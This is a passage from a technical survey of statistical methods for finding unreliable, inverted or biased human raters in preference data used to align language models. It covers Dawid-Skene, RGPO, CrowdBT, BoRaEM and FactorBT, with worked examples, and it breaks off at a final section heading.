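Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid-Skene model to preference data. Their method, RGPO, allows three responses (the first reply is better, the second is better, or they tie), so each rater has a three-by-three matrix.

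After running EM, RGPO keeps the most probable answer for each pair and drops the pairs it classes as ties. It then gives each rater a reliability score q, the average of the three chances of being right:

q = (C(first, first) + C(tie, tie) + C(second, second)) / 3.

Next it adds up the raters' votes for each reply, weighted by q and leaving out ties. If P is the resulting share of the vote for one reply, the pair's consistency is

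s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

This is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the weighted vote splits evenly. The method then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ controls how strongly the weights vary, so pairs on which reliable raters agree have more influence on training.

The researchers tested RGPO on two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and combined it with DPO and two variants called SimPO and IPO. The table shows how often the trained models beat an older GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after a correction for reply length:

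| Data and method | Llama, without RGPO | Llama, with RGPO | Qwen, without RGPO | Qwen, with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

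With two other measures included, results improved in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. Some of the largest were with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had made both models worse.

Choosing the answers with the Dawid-Skene model mattered more than weighting the loss. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, removing the weights cut the score from 38.3% to 37.5%. Keeping the weights but choosing the answers by simple voting cut it to 35.8%, almost the same as ordinary DPO.

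It is less clear that the benefit came from identifying unreliable raters. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, up from 12% under simple voting, so it trained on 19% fewer pairs. Dropping disputed pairs could help by itself. As a check, Huang and colleagues removed votes that raters had marked as unsure. This helped less than RGPO did, but it removed only 4% of the votes. A better check would drop the 19% of pairs on which raters were most evenly split. Huang and colleagues also report that RGPO cut training time per epoch by about 19%, as expected with 19% fewer pairs.

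### Why RGPO's reliability score misses inversion

RGPO's matrices can represent an inverted rater, but its reliability score can't distinguish one from a guesser. Consider a rater who recognizes every tie and reverses every other judgment:

| Right answer | Says first | Says tie | Says second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tie | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Second is better | 100% | 0% | 0% |

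This rater is right about ties and wrong about everything else, so q is (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3. A guesser who picks each response a third of the time has the same q. For K possible answers, Raykar and Yu extend their own score to

S = (1 / (K(K − 1))) Σ (C(t, k) − C(t′, k))²,

where the sum covers every response k and every pair of different right answers t and t′. It measures how much the rows of the matrix differ. The inverted rater scores 1 and the guesser scores 0.

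The weights in RGPO have a related problem because they use the votes as cast. Suppose three sound raters, each with q = 0.8, prefer the first reply, while the inverted rater votes for the second. Once EM has learned the inverted rater's matrix, all four votes are evidence for the first reply. But RGPO's weighted vote is only 88% for the first reply, so s falls from 1 to 0.47, and with λ = 1 the pair's training weight falls from 0.88 to 0.72. The inverted vote lowers the weight even though it makes the answer more certain. Reversing such votes before calculating the weights would fix this.

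MultiPref may have few inverted raters for this to affect. The raters' average q was 0.65, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of those below 0.4 had judged very few items. The HelpSteer2 scores don't describe individual raters, because the public data don't identify them. Huang and colleagues instead treated each rating's index number as if it identified a rater.

RGPO and Jha report opposite preferences in MultiPref. By RGPO's count of simple votes, reply A won 60% of pairs and reply B won 28%, whereas Jha found that labels favored B by 1.78 to 1. The two counts may not cover the same judgments, since RGPO used only the helpfulness ratings, but it would be odd for that to reverse the result. One of the two papers may have switched the names of the replies. RGPO's training pairs can't all have been backwards, or the models trained on them would have become worse.

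### When most raters have the scale backwards

Suppose we swap 0 and 1 in every estimated right answer for the five-rater panel, and also swap the rows of every confusion matrix. A, B and C are now right 20% of the time and E is right 80% of the time, but the probability of the recorded responses is unchanged. Because of this sign ambiguity, we can tell from the responses that A and E read the scale in opposite directions, but not which of them is correct.

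A little algebra shows where the ambiguity comes from. Suppose that the two answers are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both. Let x be twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, so that x is 0.6 for A, 0 for D and −0.6 for E. For any two raters,

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = x₁x₂.

Each pair of raters among A, B and C agrees 68% of the time, so the product for each pair is 0.36. Multiplying the products for A–B and A–C and dividing by the product for B–C gives x_A² = 0.36. So x_A is either 0.6 or −0.6, and more agreement data cannot determine the sign.

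EM usually resolves the ambiguity by starting from the raters' votes, which works if most of the informative raters understood the task. If most of them read the scale backwards, EM will settle on the reversed answers and classify the raters who read it correctly as inverted. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that with too many adversarial annotators, the model can't "separate the truth from the lies".

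Running EM from many random starting points doesn't help, because the correct solution and its mirror image fit equally well. Whitehill and colleagues found that GLAD gave nearly the same accuracy from 50 different starting points, but they drew all the starting abilities from between 0 and 4, so every run started with no rater treated as inverted.

GLAD's prior for each rater's ability is a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. This gives each rater about a 16% chance of having negative ability, so the model favors the solution in which most raters are sound. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it fails if a badly designed form misleads most raters.

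A few gold questions are better evidence. They only have to show whether the solution or its mirror image is correct for the whole pool, which takes far fewer questions than testing raters one at a time. If A, B, C and E each answer five gold questions, there are 20 informative answers. Each has an 80% chance of matching the correct solution's prediction and a 20% chance of matching the mirror image's. The mirror image would fit the 20 answers at least as well as the correct solution less than 0.3% of the time.

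### Too few shared items

The model estimates each rater's errors by comparing raters with one another. If each item has only one judgment, the data show only how often each rater answers 1 or 0, and almost any matrix can explain that. Two raters per item aren't enough either. If they agree 68% of the time, each may be right 80% of the time, or one may always be right and the other right 68% of the time. The algebra above requires three raters, each of whom shares items with the other two.

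MultiPref suits the model well because it has four judgments on every pair. In a dataset like OpenAI's Reddit summaries, raters can be usefully compared only on the questions they share. If two teams of raters have no items in common, each team has its own sign ambiguity, so the model could get one team right and the other backwards.

Each rater also needs to judge enough items. An average MultiPref rater, with 184 judgments, has about 92 for each row of a two-answer matrix. Even if the developer knew all the right answers, an estimate of 80% from 92 items would have a margin of error of about 8 points. With five items for each row, the margin would be about 35 points. To avoid trusting estimates based on little data, Raykar and Yu recalculate each score on 100 random resamples of the data and rank raters by the lower end of the resulting range.

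### Mistakes that raters share

The model works poorly when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that three people always choose the longer reply, two sound raters are each right 80% of the time, and length has nothing to do with accuracy. The three always agree, which would be a remarkable coincidence if they were making independent errors. The solution that fits best treats the longer reply as the right answer. The three misreaders then look perfect, and the two sound raters look like guessers. (Some later models allow for errors that raters share.)

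Raters can make the same mistakes without misreading the instructions. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators looking for names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. A mistaken explanation of the instructions could also spread among workers who talk to each other. Burrell and Schoenebeck, in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, cite research that found a large communication network among workers on Mechanical Turk.

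Honest disagreement creates a similar problem, because the model assumes that every item has one right answer. If most raters like detailed replies and a minority prefers short ones, the model will treat the minority's taste as a pattern of errors. Huang and colleagues say their estimated preference is a statistical summary and not meant to impose a single correct answer. RGPO still assigns lower reliability to raters who often disagree with that estimate.

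### Tests of the assumptions on real data

Burrell and Schoenebeck checked several of these assumptions on seven datasets with known right answers. The datasets include the blue birds and the smiles, as well as others for tasks such as judging whether a web page is relevant to a search.

Many theoretical papers assume that a worker has the same chance of being right on every item. To test this, the researchers compared each worker's accuracy on the two kinds of items, then shuffled the right answers 999 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. In all seven datasets, the real gap was larger than chance could plausibly explain. The median worker's gap was 41 points in the bird dataset and 6.5 points in the movie-review sentiment dataset. This supports giving each rater a full matrix instead of a single accuracy figure.

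The evidence on item difficulty is mixed. The Dawid-Skene model fit best in three of the seven datasets. In the other four, the best model had a separate difficulty for each item and treated the two kinds of items separately, though in one of those four Dawid-Skene fit better by a second measure. No model with a more complicated kind of difficulty fit best on any dataset.

Better estimates of raters' errors don't always produce much better labels. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite research showing that, when each item has around five or more labels, many advanced methods do no better than majority vote. But even if the final labels hardly change, the confusion matrices can still identify a rater who misreads the instructions and could be retrained.

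It is unclear how often these methods would find an inverted rater. Passonneau and Carpenter saw no sign of adversarial labeling in any dataset they had collected, while Raykar and Yu found one apparent case among the 39 people who labeled birds. In the web search data, Burrell and Schoenebeck found workers who were wrong on every item they judged. They excluded these workers from one part of the analysis as outliers, reasoning that the workers had judged few items and their extreme results were probably due to chance. Having each of them judge a few more items would have shown whether they were unlucky or had the task backwards.

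## Rater reliability inside the preference model

The Dawid-Skene model estimates a rater's reliability only from pairs that other people also judged. Giving each reply a score allows a less direct check. If other raters prefer reply A to B and B to C, someone who prefers C to A is probably wrong, even if nobody else has compared those two. Several models do this by adding a reliability parameter for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimating it together with the scores.

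### Two ways to add the rater

Let Δ be A's score minus B's. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced CrowdBT, in which

P(A preferred to B) = ησ(Δ) + (1 − η)σ(−Δ).

Here η is the chance that the rater reports a judgment the right way round. When η is 1, the model is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When η is ½, the rater is guessing, and when it is 0, the rater reverses every judgment. Chen and colleagues note that a rater who does this may be malicious or may "misunderstand the labeling criteria".

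The heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model, which Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, multiplies the difference in scores instead:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(βΔ).

A β of 1 gives the ordinary model, 0 gives a guesser, and a negative β gives an inverted rater. If we match the raters by setting β = 2η − 1, the models almost agree on hard pairs but not on easy ones. The table shows the chance that each rater prefers A, the better reply:

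| Rater | Hard pair (Δ = 0.5), CrowdBT | Hard pair, heterogeneous | Easy pair (Δ = 3), CrowdBT | Easy pair, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (η = 1, β = 1) | 62.2% | 62.2% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Less reliable (η = 0.8, β = 0.6) | 57.3% | 57.4% | 77.2% | 85.8% |
| Guesser (η = 0.5, β = 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Partly inverted (η = 0.2, β = −0.6) | 42.7% | 42.6% | 22.8% | 14.2% |
| Fully inverted (η = 0, β = −1) | 37.8% | 37.8% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

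In CrowdBT, a rater with an η of 0.8 reports 20% of judgments backwards, even when one response is obviously better, so their accuracy never exceeds 80%. In the heterogeneous model, mistakes become rare as the gap Δ widens. At Δ = 6, the less reliable rater is right 80% of the time under CrowdBT and 97% under the heterogeneous model. CrowdBT therefore suits a rater who sometimes forgets which button means "better", while the heterogeneous model suits one who applies the right standard but has trouble seeing small differences. GLAD has the same form as the heterogeneous model, with item easiness in place of Δ.

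Chen and colleagues had objected that an earlier model, which gave each rater a noise level, couldn't distinguish guessers from inverted raters. This objection doesn't apply to Jin and colleagues' model, because its multiplier, unlike a noise level, can be negative. Jin and colleagues also point out that Chen and colleagues' model, CrowdBT, is hard to extend to rankings of more than two items. That matters for data like InstructGPT's, which came from longer rankings.

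### How BoRaEM fits the model

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits the heterogeneous model with an algorithm called BoRaEM. The likelihood can have several peaks because β multiplies the scores, and the logistic function σ prevents a direct solution for either β or the scores. BoRaEM avoids the second problem with the following steps.

**Add an auxiliary variable.** Each comparison gets an unobserved positive number, ω, from what statisticians call the Pólya-Gamma distribution. It has no meaning for the rater or the reply. Averaging over ω gives back the original formula exactly, but for a fixed ω the log-likelihood of a comparison becomes

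½m − ½ωm²,

where m is β times the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's. This is a parabola, so ordinary algebra can find its highest point.

**Estimate ω.** The algorithm replaces ω with its expected value under the current estimates,

κ = tanh(m/2) / (2m),

or ¼ if m is 0. The value shrinks as m moves away from zero in either direction, falling to 0.12 at m = 4.

**Update each β.** If d is the chosen reply's current score minus the rejected reply's, the new value for a rater is

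β = ½Σd / (Σκd² + 1/v),

where the sums cover that rater's comparisons. The number v, normally 1, is the variance of a prior that pulls β toward zero when a rater has judged few pairs.

Suppose that E, the inverted rater from the five-person panel, has judged four pairs and currently has a β of 0.8:

| d | m = 0.8d | κ | κd² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.6 | 0.208 | 0.830 |
| −1 | −0.8 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
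| −1 | −0.8 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.247 | 0.062 |

The values of d sum to −3.5 and those of κd² sum to 1.367, so E's new β is −1.75/2.367 = −0.74. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of β depends only on whether the replies a rater chose score higher or lower in total than the replies they rejected.

The score update holds every β fixed and finds the best scores by solving a set of linear equations, one for each item. In an item's equation, a win adds half the rater's β to one side and a loss subtracts half. E's β is −0.74, so a win from E subtracts 0.37, just as a loss from a rater with a β of +0.74 would. A guesser's choices add nothing because their β is 0.

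Doubling every score and halving every β gives the same predictions, as does adding a constant to every score. BoRaEM therefore fixes the scale after each round by shifting the scores to average zero, rescaling them to a root-mean-square of 1, and adjusting each β to compensate. The algorithm repeats all these steps until the average log-likelihood improves by less than one millionth.

The algorithm starts every score at zero and every β at 0.8. The paper lists the β update before the score update, but with all scores at zero this order would set every β to zero and leave the algorithm stuck. The software presumably updates the scores first.

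Shejole and colleagues prove that, under demanding conditions, any solution to the combined update of β and the scores is close to the best one for that round. The number of comparisons must grow with the number of workers times the number of items, and the proof limits scores to between −0.1 and 0.1. With scores that close together, even a perfect rater would choose the better item at most 55% of the time. The overall procedure can still stop at a local maximum instead of the global one.

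### Tests with guessers and inverted workers

The main test used FaceAge, a dataset of 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers said which of two faces looked older. Shejole and colleagues added artificial workers who chose at random, always clicked the same side or gave inverted answers. They also tested a mixture of all three types. Each artificial worker judged about as many pairs as a real one. Artificial workers made up at most 44.4% of the pool.

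BoRaEM and the heterogeneous model, fitted by Jin and colleagues' method, held up best as the share of bad workers rose. CrowdBT came next, while ordinary Bradley-Terry declined substantially. But on the original data, modeling the raters made little difference. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method put in the right order, for the faces and for a smaller dataset on the reading difficulty of text passages:

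| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| CrowdBT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Heterogeneous, Jin and colleagues' method | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Heterogeneous, BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

FaceAge had already been filtered with gold questions to remove bad workers, which probably explains part of the small gain. CrowdBT did better on the passages and BoRaEM did very slightly better on the faces, so these results don't settle which formula better describes real mistakes. BoRaEM took under 7 seconds on the faces, compared with 83 for Jin and colleagues' method and 138 for CrowdBT.

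Adding a reliability parameter for each worker can make a preference model worse when data are sparse. In a simulation with 500 workers, 100 items and no inverted workers, models with these parameters did worse than ordinary Bradley-Terry when comparisons were few, because they had to estimate 500 extra parameters that offered little benefit. When the simulation included inverted workers, these models beat ordinary Bradley-Terry even with little data, and BoRaEM was more robust than CrowdBT below 4,000 comparisons, or eight per worker. Spreading 25,000 comparisons over 8,000 workers instead of 500 hurt every method, and CrowdBT declined much more than BoRaEM.

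Chen and colleagues' system makes better use of a small budget by repeatedly choosing both the next pair and the person to judge it. It balances what the answer would reveal about the items against what it would reveal about the rater. In a simulation that gave no weight to learning about raters, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because unreliable raters received too many pairs. On the reading passages, the balanced version reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the full labeling cost.

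### Settling the sign

These models have the same sign ambiguity as Dawid-Skene. Reversing every β and every score changes nothing, because

σ((−β)(−r_A + r_B)) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)).

In CrowdBT, reversing the scores and replacing every η with 1 − η has the same effect.

BoRaEM's prior can't determine the direction of the ranking because it is centered on zero and gives 0.8 and −0.8 equal weight. The direction comes from the positive starting value, which makes the initial scores follow the majority's answers. Starting every β at −0.8 should therefore reverse the ranking and lower accuracy on the faces from 79% to 21%. Yet Shejole and colleagues report identical performance from positive and negative starting values. Either their software corrected the direction of the final ranking, or their performance measure ignored it.

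In their simulation with inverted workers, they drew reliabilities evenly from −1 to 1, so about half the workers were inverted and neither direction had a dependable majority. BoRaEM still did well, but the paper doesn't explain how it found the right direction.

A prior centered on a positive value, like GLAD's, would break the tie. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the heterogeneous formula to rank language models from votes in "arenas", where people compare two models' replies to the same question. It breaks the tie by instead requiring the reliability parameters to add up to 1, on the assumption that most people vote responsibly.

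The raters' reliabilities can sum to a negative number even when most raters understood the task. If six sound raters each have a reliability of 0.3 and four inverted raters each have −0.5, the sum is −0.2, so constraining it to be positive would reverse the ranking.

Gold questions are safer. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters and 100 items, with ten raters judging each of 400 pairs. They started CrowdBT either with every η at 1 or with each rater's accuracy on five gold pairs:

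| Average η | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | CrowdBT, starting at 1 | CrowdBT, starting from gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

When most raters were inverted, CrowdBT without gold put only 11–12% of item pairs in the right order because it had learned the ranking accurately but in reverse. Adding gold corrected the direction.

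As with Dawid-Skene, a few gold pairs are enough to determine the sign for the whole pool. The developer can fit the model first and then check whether the better reply in these pairs usually has the higher score, so no rater has to answer them.

### What reversed answers cost

Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, prove how many comparisons it takes to find the exact set of the K highest-scoring items out of n when some answers are backwards. Each answer follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability η and the reversed model with probability 1 − η.

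If the developer knows η, correcting the results is simple. Suppose that A would beat B 70% of the time with faithful answers, and η is 0.8. The observed rate will be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. To recover the original rate, subtract 1 − η and divide by 2η − 1:

(0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.7.

The division also magnifies random error. At η = 0.6, it makes the error five times as large, so the developer needs 25 times as many comparisons for the same precision. The theorem shows that the required number grows in proportion to

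n log n / ((2η − 1)²D²),

where D is the score gap between the Kth item and the next one, as a fraction of the highest score. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

If η is unknown, Suh and colleagues first estimate it and then apply the correction. They prove that this works with a number of comparisons proportional to n log² n / ((2η − 1)⁴D⁴), but don't know whether a better method exists. The table compares the requirements with those of the same method when every answer is faithful:

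| Faithful answers | Rest reversed, η known | Rest reversed, η unknown | Rest random, η known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 70% | 6.3 times | 39 times | 2.0 times |
| 60% | 25 times | 625 times | 2.8 times |

These problems arise because the developer pools everyone's answers without tracking who gave them, and so can't reverse the inverted raters' votes. The theorem also assumes that η is above ½, so it doesn't determine the sign.

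### Putting β into a reward model

A typical face in FaceAge appears in about 55 comparisons, but raters compare most language-model replies only once. Giving each of these replies a separate score is therefore useless for judging raters. Whatever a rater's β, the model can fit the choice by adjusting the two replies' scores, which no other comparison constrains.

Arena rankings avoid the problem by scoring the language models that wrote the replies, since each model appears in many comparisons. A developer who records which model wrote each reply could do the same, then look for raters who consistently prefer replies from the weaker models. This helps only if the paired replies come from models of noticeably different quality.

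A more general solution replaces the separate scores with a reward network, r(x, y), which scores any reply y to a prompt x from its text. The network can apply what it learned from one pair to similar ones, so raters can be compared without judging the same replies. With a parameter β_s for rater s, the loss for one row becomes

loss = −log σ(β_s d), where d = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

Differentiating the loss with respect to the two scores shows how training pushes them:

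- chosen reply: +β_s σ(−β_s d)
- rejected reply: −β_s σ(−β_s d).

The function σ is always positive, so the direction depends only on β_s. When β_s is negative, training lowers the chosen reply's score and raises the rejected one's. Return to the earlier example in which A scores 2 and B scores 1, and suppose that the rater chose B:

| β_s | Loss | Push on B (chosen) | Push on A (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
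| 1 | 1.31 | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.31 | −0.27 | +0.27 |

The last row has exactly the same effect on the scores as a sound rater choosing A.

Training changes β_s in proportion to dσ(−β_s d). Each time a rater chooses the reply that the network scores lower, d is negative and β_s falls. If the network has learned the right standard from other raters, an inverted rater's β_s will drift from its starting value of 1 toward zero and then below it.

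The same network could use CrowdBT's formula, which gives very surprising choices much less weight. If a rater chooses a reply that scores 6 points lower, a β of 0.6 gives a push of 0.58. The matching CrowdBT rater, with an η of 0.8, gives a push of only 0.007, because the formula treats such a choice as a probable slip. This protects the scores from occasional reversed clicks but makes a badly wrong score harder to correct.

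### What must hold without overlap

The network has to predict sound raters' choices on pairs it hasn't trained on, but a large network may memorize the labels instead. It could give high scores to whatever E chose, which would make E look sound, and with one judgment per pair, there would be no other rater's choice to contradict those scores. A sensible precaution is to estimate each rater's β only on pairs held out from the network's training.

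Raters also need similar mixes of prompts. Suppose only one team judges the medical questions, and the whole team reads the scale backwards. The network can then learn one standard for medicine and the opposite standard for everything else, and every β would still look positive. Assigning prompts at random prevents this, as long as most raters understood the task or gold pairs determine the sign.

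Finally, the developer needs enough comparisons from each rater. Suppose the network agrees with sound raters on 65% of new pairs, and so with equally skilled inverted raters on 35%. With 100 pairs from each rater, flagging anyone who agrees with the network on 42 or fewer would catch about 94% of the inverted raters and 7% of guessers. With 20 pairs and a cutoff of 8, it would catch 76% of the inverted raters but also 25% of guessers. Unlike checks that rely on shared items, this method uses all of a rater's comparisons.

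For raters with few comparisons, the choice of prior matters. BoRaEM pulls their reliability estimates toward zero, which treats new raters as if they were guessing. Statisticians often use partial pooling instead, which pulls each estimate toward the group's average. *PEBS* (2026) applies partial pooling to a related problem, differences in how people use a scale from 0 to 100.

### Tests on language-model data

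Nobody appears to have tested a reward network with one learned β per rater at scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists several studies that use such a parameter, but some assume the developer already knows its value. Shejole and colleagues leave a version for RLHF to future work. RGPO, from Huang and colleagues, learns reliability from language-model preferences but needs several judgments on each pair.

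Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) ran the closest test in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They used 42,306 pairs from PRISM, in which no two raters judged the same pair. They kept a small language model, OPT-1.3b, fixed and trained a new scoring layer on top of it. Their formula multiplies the difference in scores by a reliability value, which can be negative and depends on the participant's age, education, experience with language models and other characteristics. Two people with the same profile get the same value, so the method can't pick out one person who read the scale backwards.

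The fitted reliability was 0.283 higher for people aged 55–64 than for the baseline group, and 0.079 lower for people unsure whether they had used a language model directly. That second group's total reliability may still be positive, so the negative difference doesn't mean that its labels were inverted. Liu, Lu and Sun set the coefficient of one characteristic to 1 to fix the scale and the sign. Their experiments on language models don't include a comparison with an ordinary reward model, so they don't show whether the reliability term helped.

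Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, did fit parameters for individual raters, but to a small dataset with a great deal of overlap. Eight clinicians rated possible answers to 57 questions about mental healthcare, with an average of 11.5 sets of ratings per question. The model has a slope and an offset for each clinician:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(offset + slope × (score of i − score of j)).

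The slope serves the same purpose as β. In preference data where i is always the reply on the left, the offset could represent a rater's habit of clicking left, which β alone can't. Lamparth and colleagues assumed that most differences between the clinicians were legitimate, so they weren't looking for raters who misread instructions.

Researchers could test this directly with MultiPref, which has four judgments on each pair. They could keep one judgment per pair, reverse all the labels from a random 5% of raters, and train a reward network with a β for each rater. The raters whose labels were reversed should have a negative β. If any other rater's β is negative, researchers could check that rater's labels against the three held-out judgments on each pair.

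## Misreadings that are partial or shared by many raters

A single reliability parameter can miss a mistake that affects only one kind of item, and it can be high for raters who share a mistake.

Take the earlier example of a rater who prefers a refusal whenever a request sounds dangerous, even if it is harmless. Suppose this rater judges 200 pairs that several sound raters also judged:

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Agrees with the majority | Rate |
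|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reply refuses | 160 | 138 | 86% |
| One refuses, and the request is dangerous | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| One refuses, and the request only sounds dangerous | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| All pairs | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The rater agrees with the majority on only 12 of the 40 pairs with a refusal, or 30%. Someone guessing at random would agree on 12 or fewer less than 1% of the time. The rater's overall agreement rate of 75%, taken alone, would suggest a decent rater who makes some slips.

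The rater picked the refusal in 38 of those 40 pairs, which shows the cause. Someone who had reversed the scale for these pairs would have rejected the refusal when the request was dangerous.

Checking many raters on many kinds of item produces false alarms. MultiPref's 227 raters and six kinds of pair would give 1,362 agreement rates, and a test that wrongly flags 1% of them would produce about 14 false alarms. Confirming each suspicion on new items is safer.

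### Which features drive a rater's choices

Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options, can check several suspected criteria at once. For one rater, the developer could fit

log(P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)) = a + b(r_A − r_B) + c₁L + c₂F + c₃E.

Here A is the reply on the left, and r_A and r_B are scores estimated from other raters' choices. L is A's length minus B's, in hundreds of words. F is 1 if only A refuses, −1 if only B refuses, and 0 otherwise. E is the number of factual errors in A minus the number in B.

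The coefficient b is interpreted like β in the last section, so a negative value suggests an inverted rater. A large a suggests a habit of clicking one side. The scores already reflect how much other raters care about length, refusals and errors, so c₁, c₂ and c₃ measure how far this rater departs from them. All three should be near zero for a rater who applies the same standard as everyone else.

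Suppose b is 1 and c₁ is 0.5, and A scores one point higher but B is 300 words longer. The right side is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the rater chooses A 38% of the time instead of 73%.

This method can find only the criteria that the developer thought to measure. It also fails if the longer reply is nearly always the more accurate one, because raters who favor length and raters who favor accuracy then make nearly the same choices. A large coefficient may also reflect a rater's taste rather than a misreading if the instructions don't cover that feature.

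### FactorBT and position bias

Regression assumes that a rater weighs quality and irrelevant features together. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, instead assume that a rater switches between them. In their model, FactorBT,

P(A preferred to B) = wσ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − w)σ(x·u).

The rater judges by quality with probability w and otherwise reacts to features that shouldn't matter, such as a reply's position. The list x has 1 for each feature that only reply A has, −1 for each that only reply B has and 0 for the rest. The list u has the strength of the rater's reaction to each feature, and x·u is the sum of the products of matching items in the two lists.

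For example, suppose a rater judges by quality 70% of the time (w = 0.7) and otherwise picks the longer reply 95% of the time. If A scores three points higher, the rater chooses A 95% of the time when A is longer but only 68% of the time when B is. CrowdBT has no term for such a bias, so a rater who always clicks left gets an η near ½, as a random guesser would.

FactorBT suits a rater who is sometimes careless, but it can't represent the rater above who favors refusals. When neither reply has any of the features, x·u is 0 and the second part of the formula gives each reply a 50% chance. To agree with the majority on 86% of ordinary pairs, the rater needs a w of at least 0.72. Under the model, they would then choose a clearly worse refusal at most 28% of the time, but this rater did so in 28 of 30 pairs. Regression can fit both figures because a large weight on refusals doesn't change its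 predictions for pairs without one.

Bugakova and colleagues tested FactorBT on the reading-difficulty passages that Chen and colleagues had used for CrowdBT. They added artificial workers who always chose the first passage, up to one for every real worker. Only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable as they added more. It was also the most accurate before they added any, which suggests that some real workers tended to choose by position.

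Bugakova and colleagues also compared search results from Google and Yandex, using workers on Yandex's own crowdsourcing platform. One test put Google's first page of results against Yandex's fifth. FactorBT and ordinary Bradley-Terry correctly favored Google no matter how many artificial left-clickers were added. In another test, Yandex had the better results, and half the artificial workers always clicked left while the other half always chose Yandex. FactorBT and CrowdBT both favored Yandex, but the researchers found CrowdBT steadier and couldn't explain why. One possible reason is that FactorBT can't easily separate a preference for Yandex from a preference for good results when both lead to the same choices.

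Estimates for individual raters were rough. In a simulation with about 40 comparisons per rater, the estimated reactions to the two irrelevant features correlated with the true values at only 0.50 and 0.47, compared with 0.81 for the parameter that determines w.

In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) give each rater a single position term and assume that it is zero for most raters. They distinguish raters who always click one side from those who do so only when tired or confused, whom nobody could spot by eye. To limit false alarms, they pair each rater's position term with a decoy, an artificial variable that relates to the rest of the data in a similar way but has no real effect. How often the method picks decoys shows how many of its other detections are likely to be false.

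In a simulation with 150 raters, 50 of them biased, the method found 48 to 50 of the biased raters. About 10–13% of its detections were false, close to the 10% target. In a real dataset of age comparisons, it flagged 17 people. Three had clicked the same side every time, and another had clicked left 213 times and right 66 times. Developers could adapt this approach to other features, such as refusals, when they test many raters at once.

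### Comparing raters of equal overall standing

Psychometrics, the study of tests and questionnaires, has a related check, called differential item functioning, for items that people from different groups answer differently despite equal overall performance. Graziotin et al. (2020), in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering*, give the example of a programming question that uses imperial units, which European developers could get wrong even if they know how to program.

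To use this on raters, suppose that two trainers each taught 80 people, and the developer suspects that one trainer explained the rule about rounded numbers badly. The developer gives everyone a gold question about rounding and groups the raters by their scores on other items:

| Score on other items | Team 1 right | Team 1 wrong | Team 2 right | Team 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
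| Middling | 27 | 13 | 12 | 28 |

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the rows into one odds ratio. In each row, it multiplies team 1's right answers by team 2's wrong ones and divides by the number of people, then does the same with the other two counts:

(36 × 20/80 + 27 × 28/80) / (4 × 20/80 + 13 × 12/80) = 18.45 / 2.95 ≈ 6.3.

Among raters with similar overall scores, the odds of a right answer are therefore about six times as high in team 1. Graziotin et al. list two other methods, logistic regression and models that estimate ability and item difficulty together. They caution that a difference doesn't prove the item is biased, so someone still has to investigate the cause.

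The check works best when a group misreads only a few items. If team 2 misread everything, its scores on the other items would fall too, and the method would compare team 2's best raters with team 1's worst.

### Why shared mistakes look like accuracy

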